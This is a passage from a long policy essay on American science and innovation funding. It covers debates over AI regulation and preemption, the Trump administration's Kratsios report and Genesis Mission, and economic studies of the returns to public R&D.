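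Solyndra, the bankrupt solar company, is a mixed example too, because private investors also misjudged it badly. They had put in $1.1 billion, about twice what the government lent. Mingardi answers that private investors lose their own money, while the government loses everybody's. That gives private investors a stronger reason to be careful, even if it didn't prevent their losses here.

Finally, lists of public successes leave out the failures. The Washington Examiner's *In defense of the entrepreneur* calls this McCloskey and Mingardi's main objection to Mazzucato. Josh Lerner, a Harvard economist who supports some public help for new firms, thinks there have been dozens or even hundreds of failures for each effective intervention.

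A count of failures is also weak evidence, because venture capitalists too expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose a fund puts 10 into each of 20 projects, 19 fail completely, and the last returns 500. The fund has made a profit of 300 on the 200 it spent. A public programme should likewise be judged by all its costs and all its benefits. The venture capital figures also have the fault that Thierer and Haaland find in Mazzucato's list, since companies that reached the stock market are the survivors.

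### Private money and no licences for AI

These writers want private investors to decide which technical approaches to AI get funded. Stephen Moore, an economist who has long campaigned for lower taxes, wrote in The Washington Times (2025) that America won the internet age because it left new companies alone while Europe regulated and subsidised them. He wants the government neither to subsidise AI companies nor to interfere with them. In 2021 Thierer and Haaland objected to a federal commission's call for $40 billion of new government investment in AI. They argued that nobody could know how much spending would produce a breakthrough and that venture capitalists should bear more of the risk. Private investors did go on to supply far more money than the government. But Thierer and Haaland also counted on export controls, a highly targeted policy, to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of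 China.

Thierer (2025), in his testimony *AI at a Crossroads*, told a House subcommittee that America takes a "try-first" approach to technology and Europe a "regulate-first" one. He argued that the country would not lead in computing if "50 State Computer Bureaus" had been able to license it. He opposes a system in which AI developers need permission first, but he accepts other forms of oversight. States would still enforce their ordinary laws on consumer protection and discrimination after someone had done harm, and Congress might add rules on transparency or liability. Federal standards bodies would oversee the safety of frontier models.

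Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). (A DMV is the state office that issues driving licences.) *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares the idea to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs to enter the market. Another Washington Examiner piece supports voluntary testing instead, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already has agreements with most frontier companies.

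The obvious reply, in Fortune's headline, is that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. A rule can help Anthropic and still be a good rule, just as drug approval keeps out both small competitors and dangerous drugs. Permissionless innovation has always made an exception for serious harm, so the disagreement is about how dangerous frontier models are, which the history of the internet can't tell us. Trying first works well when people can correct a mistake afterwards, but much less well when a single mistake could be a catastrophe.

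### One national rule

Thierer also wants Congress to override, or *preempt*, state laws on frontier models. When he testified, more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country. A small company would struggle to follow dozens of different rules, and a California law can in practice bind a company everywhere. The Senate had defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws that July, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress to preempt certain state laws temporarily. The White House asked for preemption on 20 March, and the Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) welcomed the request.

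Asking for freedom from state rules is awkward for people who believe in dispersed knowledge. If nobody knows the best way to develop AI, probably nobody knows the best way to regulate it, and fifty states could try different rules. The law professor Neil Richards told the House Judiciary Committee much the same, adding that law can help innovation by giving customers the confidence to adopt a new product. Thierer answers that states can't experiment separately when one large state's rules apply in effect to everyone. That is a good argument about rules for building models, which companies sell nationally, but a poor one about how a state's own schools or police use AI, which he would leave to the states. Capture is a danger here too, since large technology companies are among those pushing for freedom from state rules.

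A single national rule also lets one government impose heavy regulation on the whole country. In 2026 the Trump administration, which had begun with a light touch, put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models. It later did the same to OpenAI's, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another group that favours light regulation, objected even though they disagree with Anthropic about policy. In the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, they warn that arbitrary and unexplained controls will make companies slow to release new models.

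An article in Lawfare adds that customers who suddenly lose access will look for alternatives, and that the easiest to find are Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Price and quality surely explain some of that rise, and much of it may have come before the controls. Still, Thierer's proposal would take power from the states and leave it with a federal government that has already used its powers in ways he opposes.

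## The case for combining state direction with deregulation

The Trump administration wants the state to direct the development of AI and other technologies, but to regulate the people building them less. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, set out the reasoning in a White House report that he wrote as a successor to Bush's. Trump had asked for it in a letter that recalled Roosevelt's letter to Bush. Kratsios wrote that "permissionless innovation must be married to strategic purpose". In his view, the government should choose the technologies that matter most and organise national efforts to develop them, while requiring builders to get fewer permissions.

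The administration had already taken this approach to AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to find and remove rules that slow AI down. It also called for public scientific datasets, automated laboratories, computing power for academics, faster permits for data centres and help with exports. The plan combines the two aims by saying that agencies that fund AI should consider whether a state's AI laws are too restrictive before funding projects there. The government would then be using its spending power, a tool of industrial policy, to encourage states to deregulate.

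### The passive model

Kratsios thinks postwar American policy rested on an unspoken bargain that the government would fund basic research, protect intellectual property and keep markets open, and technological strength would follow by itself. He calls this the "passive model". In his account, it worked for a generation and then failed because other governments shielded their own markets and helped their firms turn American discoveries, such as new batteries and flat-panel displays, into products.

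"Passive" is a poor description of the government in the years when the United States gained its lead. It spent most of its research money on development, largely of weapons, and bought many of the results. It also sent people to the Moon, which Kratsios cites as an example of what the state can do when it chooses to. "Passive" fits civilian manufacturing much better, since Washington usually let firms decide where to make things. It did sometimes intervene, as it did with the SEMATECH chip consortium from 1987. The history supports a narrower complaint than his, that the government paid for a great deal of invention but made little effort to keep the factories at home.

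Kratsios's alternative is also only partly free-market. He wants free entry for firms and few permission requirements, but he blames free trade for hollowing out American industry and welcomes Trump's shift away from it. He also thinks the country relies too heavily on foreign students, who made up about half of the 2024 doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics with confirmed plans. Thierer and Haaland, the free-market writers who accept public funding of basic research, also want free trade and liberal immigration. The administration has taken mostly domestic deregulation from their side.

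### Fewer permissions, more direction

Kratsios's main example of over-regulation is nuclear power. A company with an advanced reactor design spends five or six years in discussions with the regulator before applying, then up to four more years getting the design certified. One company's application ran to 12,000 pages, with more than two million pages of supporting documents, and the Department of Energy spent over $600 million to support the process, in effect paying to satisfy the government's own regulator. In a case like this, deregulation and public funding complement each other, because a quicker review makes the same subsidy go further. But Kratsios doesn't say how much of the paperwork made reactors safer, so it is hard to judge how much the regulator could drop.

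Most of his other examples, such as drug trials and rocket tests, also come from the physical world. He observes that talented builders have moved into software because it is the least regulated field. His examples are therefore better evidence about the power stations and factories that AI companies need than about AI models, which are software.

He also wants states to experiment with regulation, and calls federalism "one of America's greatest assets". Four months earlier, the White House had asked Congress to override state AI laws. The states he praises all made things easier for companies: Arizona let robotaxis onto its roads early, Utah let firms test products under relaxed rules, and Wyoming wrote laws to suit blockchain companies. If states may experiment only by loosening their rules, they can't find out whether stricter ones would work better.

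Kratsios would open federal laboratories to more companies. The Energy Department runs 28 research facilities for outside users, including X-ray sources that no start-up could afford to build. It has mostly chosen users on academic merit, which suits academics planning a paper but not a firm that must test a product before its money runs out. He would also give weight to commercial urgency and use the firms' fees to expand the facilities. Companies could use idle machines with little harm to science. On fully booked machines, they would take time from universities until the fees had paid for more capacity.

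For larger problems, Kratsios wants national efforts like the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 when many leading biologists argued that the money would be better spent on individual grants. He cites an estimate that $3.8 billion in federal spending generated $796 billion in economic activity. That ratio of about 200 to 1 doesn't measure profit, because economic activity includes what firms spent on wages and materials, which they could have used for something else. A private company, Celera, also set out to sequence the genome in 1998, so some of the activity would probably have happened without the public project, though perhaps later and with less of the data open to everyone.

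Kratsios's most revealing example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the smallest features on advanced chips. In 1997 a consortium of chip companies hired three national laboratories to develop it. They had a prototype by 2001 and filed more than 150 patents, but the only company that can make the machines today is European. Kratsios rightly uses the case both as a model of a good consortium and as a warning about letting others profit from American discoveries. The consortium solved an engineering problem that its members shared, but that did nothing to keep the manufacturing in America. Consortia are a good remedy for coordination failures, but addressing his main complaint would require something else, such as subsidies with conditions or a tariff.

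Someone also has to choose which technologies to support. Kratsios accepts that no country can lead in everything, and he would concentrate on "platforms", technologies that many others depend on, as computing depends on chips. The administration's list of national missions covers AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors. That includes most of high technology, so the list does little to set priorities, although some targets are specific, such as returning Americans to the Moon by 2028. Kratsios says the government should "shape the arena rather than direct discovery", which is close to Mazzucato's idea of choosing a direction and supporting anyone willing to help. This approach weakens Hayek's objection about scattered knowledge, but officials still have to know which platforms will matter.

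### National power industries

*Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5*, from Robert Atkinson's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), offers a stricter rule for choosing industries. It ranks them by their importance to "national power", roughly the ability to resist a hostile country that cuts off supplies. Weapons come first, followed by "dual-use" industries that serve both civilians and the armed forces, such as semiconductors, pharmaceuticals, machine tools and advanced software. Losing these dual-use industries would cripple others, and they would take years to rebuild. The lowest rank goes to furniture, toys and other goods the country could do without for a while or soon learn to make again.

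ITIF puts "enabling" industries, such as cars, in between. Americans who couldn't buy new cars could drive their old ones for years, but the makers of tanks and military trucks use the same suppliers and skills as carmakers. This is reasonable for cars, but the category could grow to include many other industries. Many manufacturers share a supplier or a skill with some defence contractor, and those with good lobbyists will use that link to argue that they belong in it.

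ITIF also thinks the government funds the wrong kind of research. NASA uses a nine-step scale to rate how ready a technology is, from a basic principle to a working system. According to ITIF, much federal research is at steps 1 and 2 and most private research is at steps 7 to 9, so promising ideas run out of money in between, in the so-called "valley of death". Only 1% of American government R&D is aimed at industrial technology, compared with 29% in South Korea, although ITIF accepts that defence, energy and health research also help industry. Most of the benefits of basic research also go to other countries, because scientists publish their results. ITIF would therefore put much more money into applied research, whose results American firms can keep.

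Nelson and Arrow wanted public money for research because the benefits of research spread beyond the firm that pays for it. ITIF worries that they also spread beyond the country. The worry is fair, but it can lead to bad funding choices. Suppose two projects each cost 100. A study in basic chemistry would bring Americans 150 and foreigners 250, but any firm that paid for it would earn only 20. A new way of forging metal would bring Americans 180 and foreigners 20, and the firm that developed it would earn 120. The forging project would bring Americans more, but the firm would do it without a grant, so a grant adds nothing. A grant for the chemistry leaves Americans 50 better off, even though most of the benefit goes abroad.

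ITIF can reply that it has in mind the valley of death, the stage where firms don't invest on their own. Whether they would is the right test, but somebody has to apply it to each project. In a budget memo attached to the Kratsios report, the White House says that an agency proposing much more late-stage development should justify why the work would not happen without federal support. Officials who take this question seriously will find it hard to answer, because a company that wants the money has an incentive to say that it wouldn't go ahead alone.

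ITIF would combine this change of direction with much more money. It calculates that federal R&D spending has fallen from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to about 0.62%. It would double DARPA's budget over five years and create a civilian counterpart with at least $20 billion a year by its fifth year. It offers scientists a "grand new bargain", in which Congress doesn't cut their funding and they do much more research that helps the country compete with China. ITIF admires the administration's AI programme for science but attacks the administration for withdrawing most of the funding for Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a shared chip-research centre under the CHIPS Act. So people can agree with the administration about directing research and still think it is spending too little.

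### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the administration's main attempt to direct AI research. Trump's November 2025 order assigned it to the Department of Energy. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former director of IBM Research, leads the mission. In an interview for Scientific American (Nuwer, 2026, *Darío Gil*), he compares AI and quantum computers to telescopes and microscopes, as new instruments for understanding very complex things.

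Genesis aims to apply AI to science rather than to win a race for the most capable general model, despite the order's comparison with the Manhattan Project. Kratsios notes that American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, and concludes that the government adds little by funding "AI in the abstract". It can do more by applying AI to scientific problems whose solutions would help many fields. This division of labour is sensible and consistent with Nelson and Arrow's reasoning.

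The order directs the department to connect its supercomputers, AI models, datasets and scientific instruments into a single platform. The seventeen national laboratories that run most of this equipment employ about 40,000 people and receive some $20 billion a year. In one part of the plan, an AI model proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next. Kratsios hopes that this could bring a new material from the laboratory into use in two years instead of around twenty. But he warns that no amount of intelligence can make cells divide faster or build a factory overnight, and some of the twenty years must be spent on steps like these.

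He also explains that today's AI suits problems with a vast number of possible answers, plenty of well-organised data and a clear measure of success. Predicting protein shapes met all three conditions. Researchers had decades of measured structures to train on, and a regular contest showed whose predictions were best. The order called for at least 20 challenges, and Zhang (2026) reports that the department published a list of 26 in February. They range from manufacturing to nuclear fusion. That makes Genesis more like an ordinary research programme with unusually good tools than like the Manhattan Project.

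The mission's overall goal is to double "the productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires growth of about 7% a year. Kratsios cites a study in which research productivity in chipmaking fell by about 7% a year, because each improvement needed more researchers than the last. If the rest of science is like chipmaking, Genesis has to reverse that decline and raise productivity at about the same rate.

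Judging whether it has succeeded requires a measure of scientific productivity, and Kratsios gives good reasons to distrust the obvious ones. AI makes papers so easy to produce that paper and citation counts will soon mean little. Productivity is also a ratio of results to spending, so a government that halved its research budget without losing any results would double productivity without getting any more science.

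### How much money is in Genesis

In July 2026, around 15 federal agencies announced commitments of more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission as a whole. The mission also chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, links these awards to a call for proposals worth $293 million in total, or about $1 million per project. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, mistakenly describes the $5 billion as funding the 278 projects, which would come to about $18 million each.

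Kratsios complains that when an agency can support just one proposal in ten, "the noise begins to drown out the signal" in the reviewers' scores. By that standard, reviewers had an even harder job at the Genesis Mission, which could fund only about one application in eighteen.

Much of the money isn't new. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, looked at the $320 million in awards for building the platform and the roughly $294 million for research teams. Its *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* finds that most of this money comes from the Energy Department's regular annual budget or from funds the laboratories spend at their own discretion. Some comes from the tax and spending law Trump signed in 2025.

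In October 2026, eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, with Anthropic and Google also contributing. The pledges consist of AI tools and credits for computing time, so they are hard to compare with cash. A credit may cost the company much less than its face value, especially if the company has idle computers. Credits can also be good marketing, since researchers who build their work around one company's tools may have to keep paying for them. Still, they help university teams that could never have afforded the computing time.

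The companies' pledges may only resemble the crowding in that Mazzucato expects. Wilkinson points out that large teams had to have a private partner to apply for the $293 million. Because the grant required a partner, a partner's contribution doesn't show that public money persuaded companies to do anything they wouldn't otherwise have done. They may be giving Genesis what they would have given to university research anyway.

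Genesis also has a foreign partner. In June 2026 the department and two Japanese ministries launched a $1 billion joint research effort, according to the Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for government contractors. The first project is on automated laboratories. The partnership makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China, though it is a little surprising from an administration that complains about other countries profiting from American science.

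### What the administration asked Congress for

The administration's proposed science cuts are hard to reconcile with the importance Kratsios gives science in national power. The president's budget for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half and the National Institutes of Health by about 40%. A critic quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) adds that the administration wanted 7% less for the Energy Department's Office of Science, which has paid for much of the work behind Genesis. The critic also says the administration terminated billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". Congress rejected the large cuts and kept all three budgets close to their previous levels.

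The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's office for AI and quantum computing for fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress refused. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. At the start of December, Congress had not agreed on a final figure, and the department was running on temporary funding at 2026 levels, due to expire on 11 December.

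So Congress has been more generous than the White House to science in general but less generous to the White House's favourite project. The $5 billion also depends on Congress, since agencies can pledge only what it gives them each year.

Critics say the administration is contradicting itself. In April, Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the agencies leading the AI effort faced significant cuts, which could undermine the effort's goals. AI models for science learn from experimental data, much of which comes from the kind of research the administration proposed to cut. The cuts could therefore reduce the supply of new data for the models the administration is funding.

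A narrower complaint is that Genesis has taken money from other science. In late 2025 the science journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that a reorganisation of the Energy Department would shrink its $8.2 billion Office of Science. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one observer told him. Almeida (2026) wrote in April, on a commercial blog about grants, that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories had just learned that their programme budgets would fall by about a third. He blamed the department, which he said had moved the money to Genesis after Congress refused to cut the total.

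A commercial blog is weak evidence for so large a claim, but the general direction is plausible, because a new programme funded from a flat total leaves less for other programmes. The platform and team awards together come to about $614 million, or 7.5% of the Office of Science's yearly budget, which is roughly the size of the cut that Congress refused to make. The loss to other research is smaller than this, because some of the money came from elsewhere, the department may spend it over several years, and some of the projects would have counted as good science whatever the programme was called. But even a modest overall loss could be severe for one field if the department took most of the money from it.

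Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the department's new offices would complement basic research and were not in tension with it. In AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), an interview published a year into the mission, he faced questions about the rest of the department's science budget. He thinks Genesis itself needs more money. "We are limited by funding", he told Wilkinson the same month, and he called Congress an "indispensable partner" in what he expects to be a ten-year effort. His claim that the new offices complement basic research is easiest to believe if the extra money comes. If it doesn't and Genesis keeps growing, the money will have to come from the rest of the department's science budget.

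### Reform or money

The administration's defenders reply that how the government spends research money matters more than how much it spends. Kratsios points out that the National Institutes of Health's budget has more than doubled since the 1990s without a matching rise in breakthrough treatments. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about eighty-fold since 1950. He concludes that paperwork, cautious review panels and old institutions have come to obstruct research, and that more money would mostly add to these obstacles.

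However, Kratsios's most striking figures come from private industry. Drug companies do most of the spending behind the eighty-fold fall, and chip companies employ most of the researchers behind the decline in chipmaking, so federal grant forms can't have slowed them much. A more natural explanation is that people found the easier ideas first. Kratsios considers this and answers that fields that seemed exhausted have often revived, as physics did with quantum mechanics. Such revivals are a good reason to keep looking for new ideas, but they don't justify spending less on the search.

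The case for reform is stronger on paperwork. If official requirements take 42% of scientists' time on federal projects, as in the survey that Thierer and Haaland cite, scientists have 58 hours of every 100 left for research. Halving the paperwork would leave 79, a gain of 36% at no cost to the taxpayer. If research depended only on scientists' time, this would make up for a budget cut of about a quarter, but not for a cut of more than half. It also would not replace the equipment and assistants that the lost money had paid for.

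Kratsios also wants to fund scientists for longer and let them follow their own ideas. His best evidence is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that gives scientists roughly $10 million over seven years and requires little reporting. Its investigators produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal grants. Their freedom may explain the difference, but so may the large amount of funding, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

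Some of Kratsios's reforms would need extra money at first. The budget memo asks agencies to offer more grants of five years or longer and to set aside the full cost in the first year. Suppose an agency spends 100 a year on 100 five-year projects, each costing 1 a year. It normally starts 20 new projects a year and pays 80 to continue the old ones. If it switches to paying for all five years at the start, it still owes 80 on the old projects, so it can start only 4 new ones with the remaining 20. The next year it can start 8, and it doesn't get back to 20 until the fifth year. Until then, young scientists, whom Kratsios particularly wants to help, would find it much harder to get a first grant. A temporary budget increase would avoid this, and a cut would make it worse.

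The memo also fits poorly with the rest of the Kratsios report. It tells agencies to raise the share of their money that goes to "foundational research", meaning basic research and research on fundamental questions with a use in mind, relative to later-stage development. It says the government's advantage lies in work that private firms find hard to profit from because the benefits are distant and widely shared. This is close to Bush's view, and it is most of the passive model that the report says has failed. The national missions are an exception, since the memo directs agencies to support them from discovery to demonstration. Everywhere else, an agency could meet the target without spending more on basic research, by cutting development faster.

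## Did public research raise productivity or displace private research?

American productivity grew quickly when the federal government spent most heavily on research, and more slowly afterwards. Dyèvre (2023) reports in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* that growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.1% a year in the early 1960s to 0.9% in the late 2010s, while federal research spending fell by more than half as a share of GDP. Economists use total factor productivity, the output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain, as a rough measure of technical progress.

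The two declines could be unrelated. The United States built many of its motorways in the 1950s and 1960s, which may have raised productivity growth in those decades, and the jump in oil prices in 1973 may have slowed it afterward. Congress may also have voted more money for research because new technologies already looked promising. Still, private research tripled from 0.8% to 2.4% of GDP while productivity growth was slowing, which is hard to reconcile with the view that private funding has the same effect as public funding.

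Economists look for changes in public research that had little to do with the state of the economy, such as those that followed a war or the launch of a Soviet satellite. They then trace what happened over the next ten or twenty years.

### Wartime contracts and the moon programme

The largest such change came from the wartime research office that Bush ran. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, define a cluster as one technology in one county. They measure the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from the office's contracts, and compare patenting between 1930 and 1970 in clusters with more and less of this funding.

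Before the war, patenting grew at similar rates in the clusters that would receive the most wartime funding and in those that would receive none. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT ran radar laboratories, communications patents rose nearly thirty-fold during the war and then fell back to about their prewar level. By 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

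The growth lasted even though the office existed only for the war. The wartime contractors and inventors did not produce most of the later patents. New firms started in these places or moved there, and employment grew in related industries. Later federal money helped, but Gross and Sampat find that the growth did not depend on it.

To check whether the office simply chose technologies that were about to take off, Gross and Sampat compare patenting in the United States with patenting in other countries, including Britain and France. In the technologies with the most wartime funding, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970. That makes it less likely that American electronics would have done as well without the contracts. However, Britain and France had to rebuild after the war, which may have held them back most in new and expensive fields.

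Comparing clusters doesn't measure how much the whole country gained. If an inventor moves from Cleveland to Boston, the gap between the two cities widens but the national total stays the same. Gross and Sampat acknowledge this problem. Their evidence is stronger on the direction of invention, which turned towards electronics and communications. The research they studied was applied work for the armed forces, so we can learn little from it about grants to professors.

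Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley face the same difficulty in *Moonshot* (2025), their study of the space race. They use the rivalry with the Soviet Union to separate the effect of NASA's research spending from ordinary local growth, and find lasting gains in manufacturing where NASA's contractors worked. But they judge these gains about as large as those from other kinds of government spending, so the gains are weak evidence that research in particular has large spillovers.

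### Seventy years of appropriations

For the country as a whole, the most important study is by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, which they revised in December 2025. Their method has five steps:

1. They collected the research appropriations from 1947 to 2019 of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which together fund about 90% of federal research. An appropriation is Congress's permission to spend. It comes well before much of the spending, and firms and universities may react as soon as they know the money is coming.
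2. They found 257 cases in which an agency's appropriation rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% in a year, after inflation. To learn the reasons, they read budgets, speeches, committee reports and newspapers.
3. They set aside the 46 changes that Congress had made because of short-run economic conditions, such as extra medical research money in the 2009 stimulus. They kept changes with other motives, such as answering Sputnik or fighting cancer.
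4. They estimated how productivity moved over the 15 years after each kind of change. They allowed for earlier trends in productivity, public and private research, share prices, expected military spending, and how intensively firms were using their workers and machines.
5. They did this separately for defence and nondefence research.

In simplified form, the equation in the fourth step is

productivity(t + h) = c(h) + γ(h) × change in appropriations(t) + controls(t) + error,

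where γ(h) is the effect after h quarters. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate it separately for every h up to 60.

Productivity hardly changed in the first few years after an increase in nondefence research appropriations. It then rose slowly, and the effect was statistically clear between 8 and 15 years after the increase. *Research capital* is all past research spending minus an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date. An increase in appropriations large enough to raise the government's research capital by 1% eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%.

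Other changes came in a plausible order. The number of researchers rose by up to 0.5% after three to eight years. Valuable patents increased between years 7 and 13, and the number of new science and engineering doctorates was more than 1% higher after about ten years.

Part of the 0.2% may be due to states and cities also building more schools, roads and water systems after these increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract the likely effect of this construction, using other economists' estimates of how infrastructure affects productivity. That leaves an *elasticity* of about 0.11, meaning 1% more government research capital raises productivity by about 0.11%. Nondefence research makes up about half of this capital, so the elasticity for nondefence research alone is about 0.06.

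This implies a social return of roughly 150% a year. Nondefence research capital has averaged 3.9% of GDP since the war, so it is worth 39 in an economy that produces 1,000 a year. Adding 1% to it costs 0.39 and raises yearly output by 0.06%, or 0.6, which is about 1.5 times the cost. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210%, depending on the method and on how much they attribute to infrastructure. Research capital also loses about 16% of its value each year by the official measure, so the return after depreciation is about 16 points lower.

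These returns are very high. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite estimates of 55% for private research and about 12% for public infrastructure. They suggest that nondefence research does better than private research because 34% of federal research spending goes to basic research, compared with 6% of private research spending. Their explanation fits Nelson's view of basic research.

They estimate that public research supplied about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war. It added 0.48 percentage points of the 1.98% annual growth between 1947 and 1969, and 0.25 points of the 0.98% between 1970 and 1989. Slower growth in public research would then explain nearly a quarter of the slowdown between the two periods. That is a large share for a small part of the budget, but other causes would explain most of the slowdown.

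The 150% figure is less certain than the existence of some benefit. The data cover more than seventy years but only one space race, and some of the largest changes in them come from NASA. Without NASA, the main estimate stays the same but becomes much less precise. In a stricter version that also estimates defence research separately, leaving out NASA makes the result too uncertain to rule out zero. Leaving out the years around 1960 also weakens the evidence. The elasticity also depends on how fast knowledge goes out of date, which nobody measures well.

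The figure is also an average over the whole postwar period. If the elasticity stayed at 0.06 while nondefence research capital doubled as a share of GDP, the return would fall to about 77%. That would still be excellent, but multiplying all the new money in a very large increase by 1.5 would overstate the gain.

### Evidence from firms and patents

Dyèvre uses data on listed American firms and their patents from 1950 to 2020. Each firm works in some of the same technologies as particular federal agencies. When a war, the space race or the 1973 oil shock changed an agency's budget, the public research available to firms in that agency's technologies changed more than it did for other firms. Dyèvre finds that 1% more exposure to public research raised a firm's productivity by 0.14 to 0.21%. The effect also appears for whole industries, so firms were not merely taking business from their direct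 competitors.

Dyèvre compares public with private research using chance differences in patent approval. The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are more lenient than others, so a firm may have more patented inventions in its field by luck. Dyèvre estimates from these differences that publicly funded inventions did three times as much for other firms' productivity as privately funded ones. However, the choice of examiner affects which inventions get patents after the research is done, so the estimate is less informative about what another dollar of research would achieve.

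Dyèvre then builds these results into a model of the whole economy, in which the decline of public research explains about a third of the productivity slowdown, somewhat more than Fieldhouse and Mertens find. His estimates may not fit the whole economy, because they come from listed firms, which are much larger than most, and small firms in his data gain more from public research.

Studies of single agencies support the idea that the benefits spread widely. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) used quirks in the National Institutes of Health's funding rules to find grants that depended partly on luck. Dyèvre reports that an extra $10 million led to 1.4 more patents in the medical field it was meant for and 2.2 more in other fields. Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied an Energy Department programme for small businesses and found that the firms kept only a quarter to a half of the value of the resulting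 patents. Both results fit the economic argument for subsidies.

In *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026) sort American patents filed between 1950 and 2015 by who paid for the research and who owned the result. Publicly funded patents with private owners, such as universities or start-ups, make up only 2% of the total. Yet unexpected increases in these patents explain about a fifth of the medium-term swings in productivity, those lasting around eight years or more. Patents that the government both funded and owned had no clear effect on average, although a few were very important.

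This fifth is different from Fieldhouse and Mertens's fifth, which is a share of productivity growth. An input in steady supply can matter greatly for growth without explaining any of the swings. Patents are also a poor measure of how much research the government pays for. Gazzani and colleagues divide total spending by the number of patents and get $25.1 million for each publicly funded patent, against $0.82 million for each private one. Much public research was presumably never meant to produce a patent.

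They estimate that a dollar of public research spending adds $8.86 to GDP over about eight years, and a private dollar $4.72. The 68% confidence ranges are wide, at $4.60 to $13 for public spending and $1.20 to $8.20 for private. In a July 2026 version, *Where Do Technology Shocks Come From?*, they still put the social return to public research at about twice that of private research. They describe their main results as correlations that allow for many other influences. They check these results partly with Fieldhouse and Mertens's record of appropriations, so the two studies are not fully independent.

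### What happens to private research

Even if public research takes scientists away from industry, as Kealey argues, society can still gain. Suppose the government hires ten scientists for a project worth 200 to society, and four of them would otherwise have done private research worth a total of 50. Crowding out then reduces society's gain from 200 to 150.

Estimates for the whole economy already include any losses from displaced private research. If public projects had displaced more valuable private ones, productivity would have fallen, and Fieldhouse and Mertens would have found a negative effect. Their 0.2% estimate is net of any displacement within the United States.

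The displaced research can still be a serious loss. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) uses a model to estimate that an extra dollar of private research costs society $1.20 and brings it only about $1.08 if no knowledge passes between firms. When the model includes these knowledge spillovers, the social benefit of research exceeds its cost at nearly all the firms that generate them. A government that hires scientists away from those firms therefore gives up some spillovers to gain others.

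Most recent evidence suggests that private research grows when public research does. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that each extra dollar of nondefence research capital was associated with up to 20 cents more private research capital. Gazzani and colleagues estimate 73 cents of extra private research spending per public dollar over eight years. The number of researchers and doctorates also rose, which suggests that the higher spending paid for more research, not only higher salaries for the same scientists.

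*Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature for the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of its proposals. A well-known survey in 2000 called the evidence "ambivalent", but later studies mostly find that public research attracts private money. The office assumes that a federal dollar brings in 25 cents from elsewhere over ten years. This is crowding in, as Mazzucato expects, but on a modest scale, and the government still pays for most of the extra research.

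Ashish Arora and colleagues give the best reason for doubt in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023). They separate the effects of the knowledge universities publish, the people they train and the inventions they make. To isolate changes in public research that firms did not cause, they use shifts in agency budgets that came from the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. Trained scientists helped established companies innovate. University inventions replaced the companies' own and reduced their research, perhaps because start-ups used the inventions to compete with them. Published knowledge by itself had little or no effect.

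These results are compatible with a gain for the whole economy. If a start-up develops a university's invention better than an established company would have, the company's research falls and everyone else benefits. But the results count against the linear model, and they suggest that training scientists is a safer use of public money than funding inventions that firms already have the skills to make.

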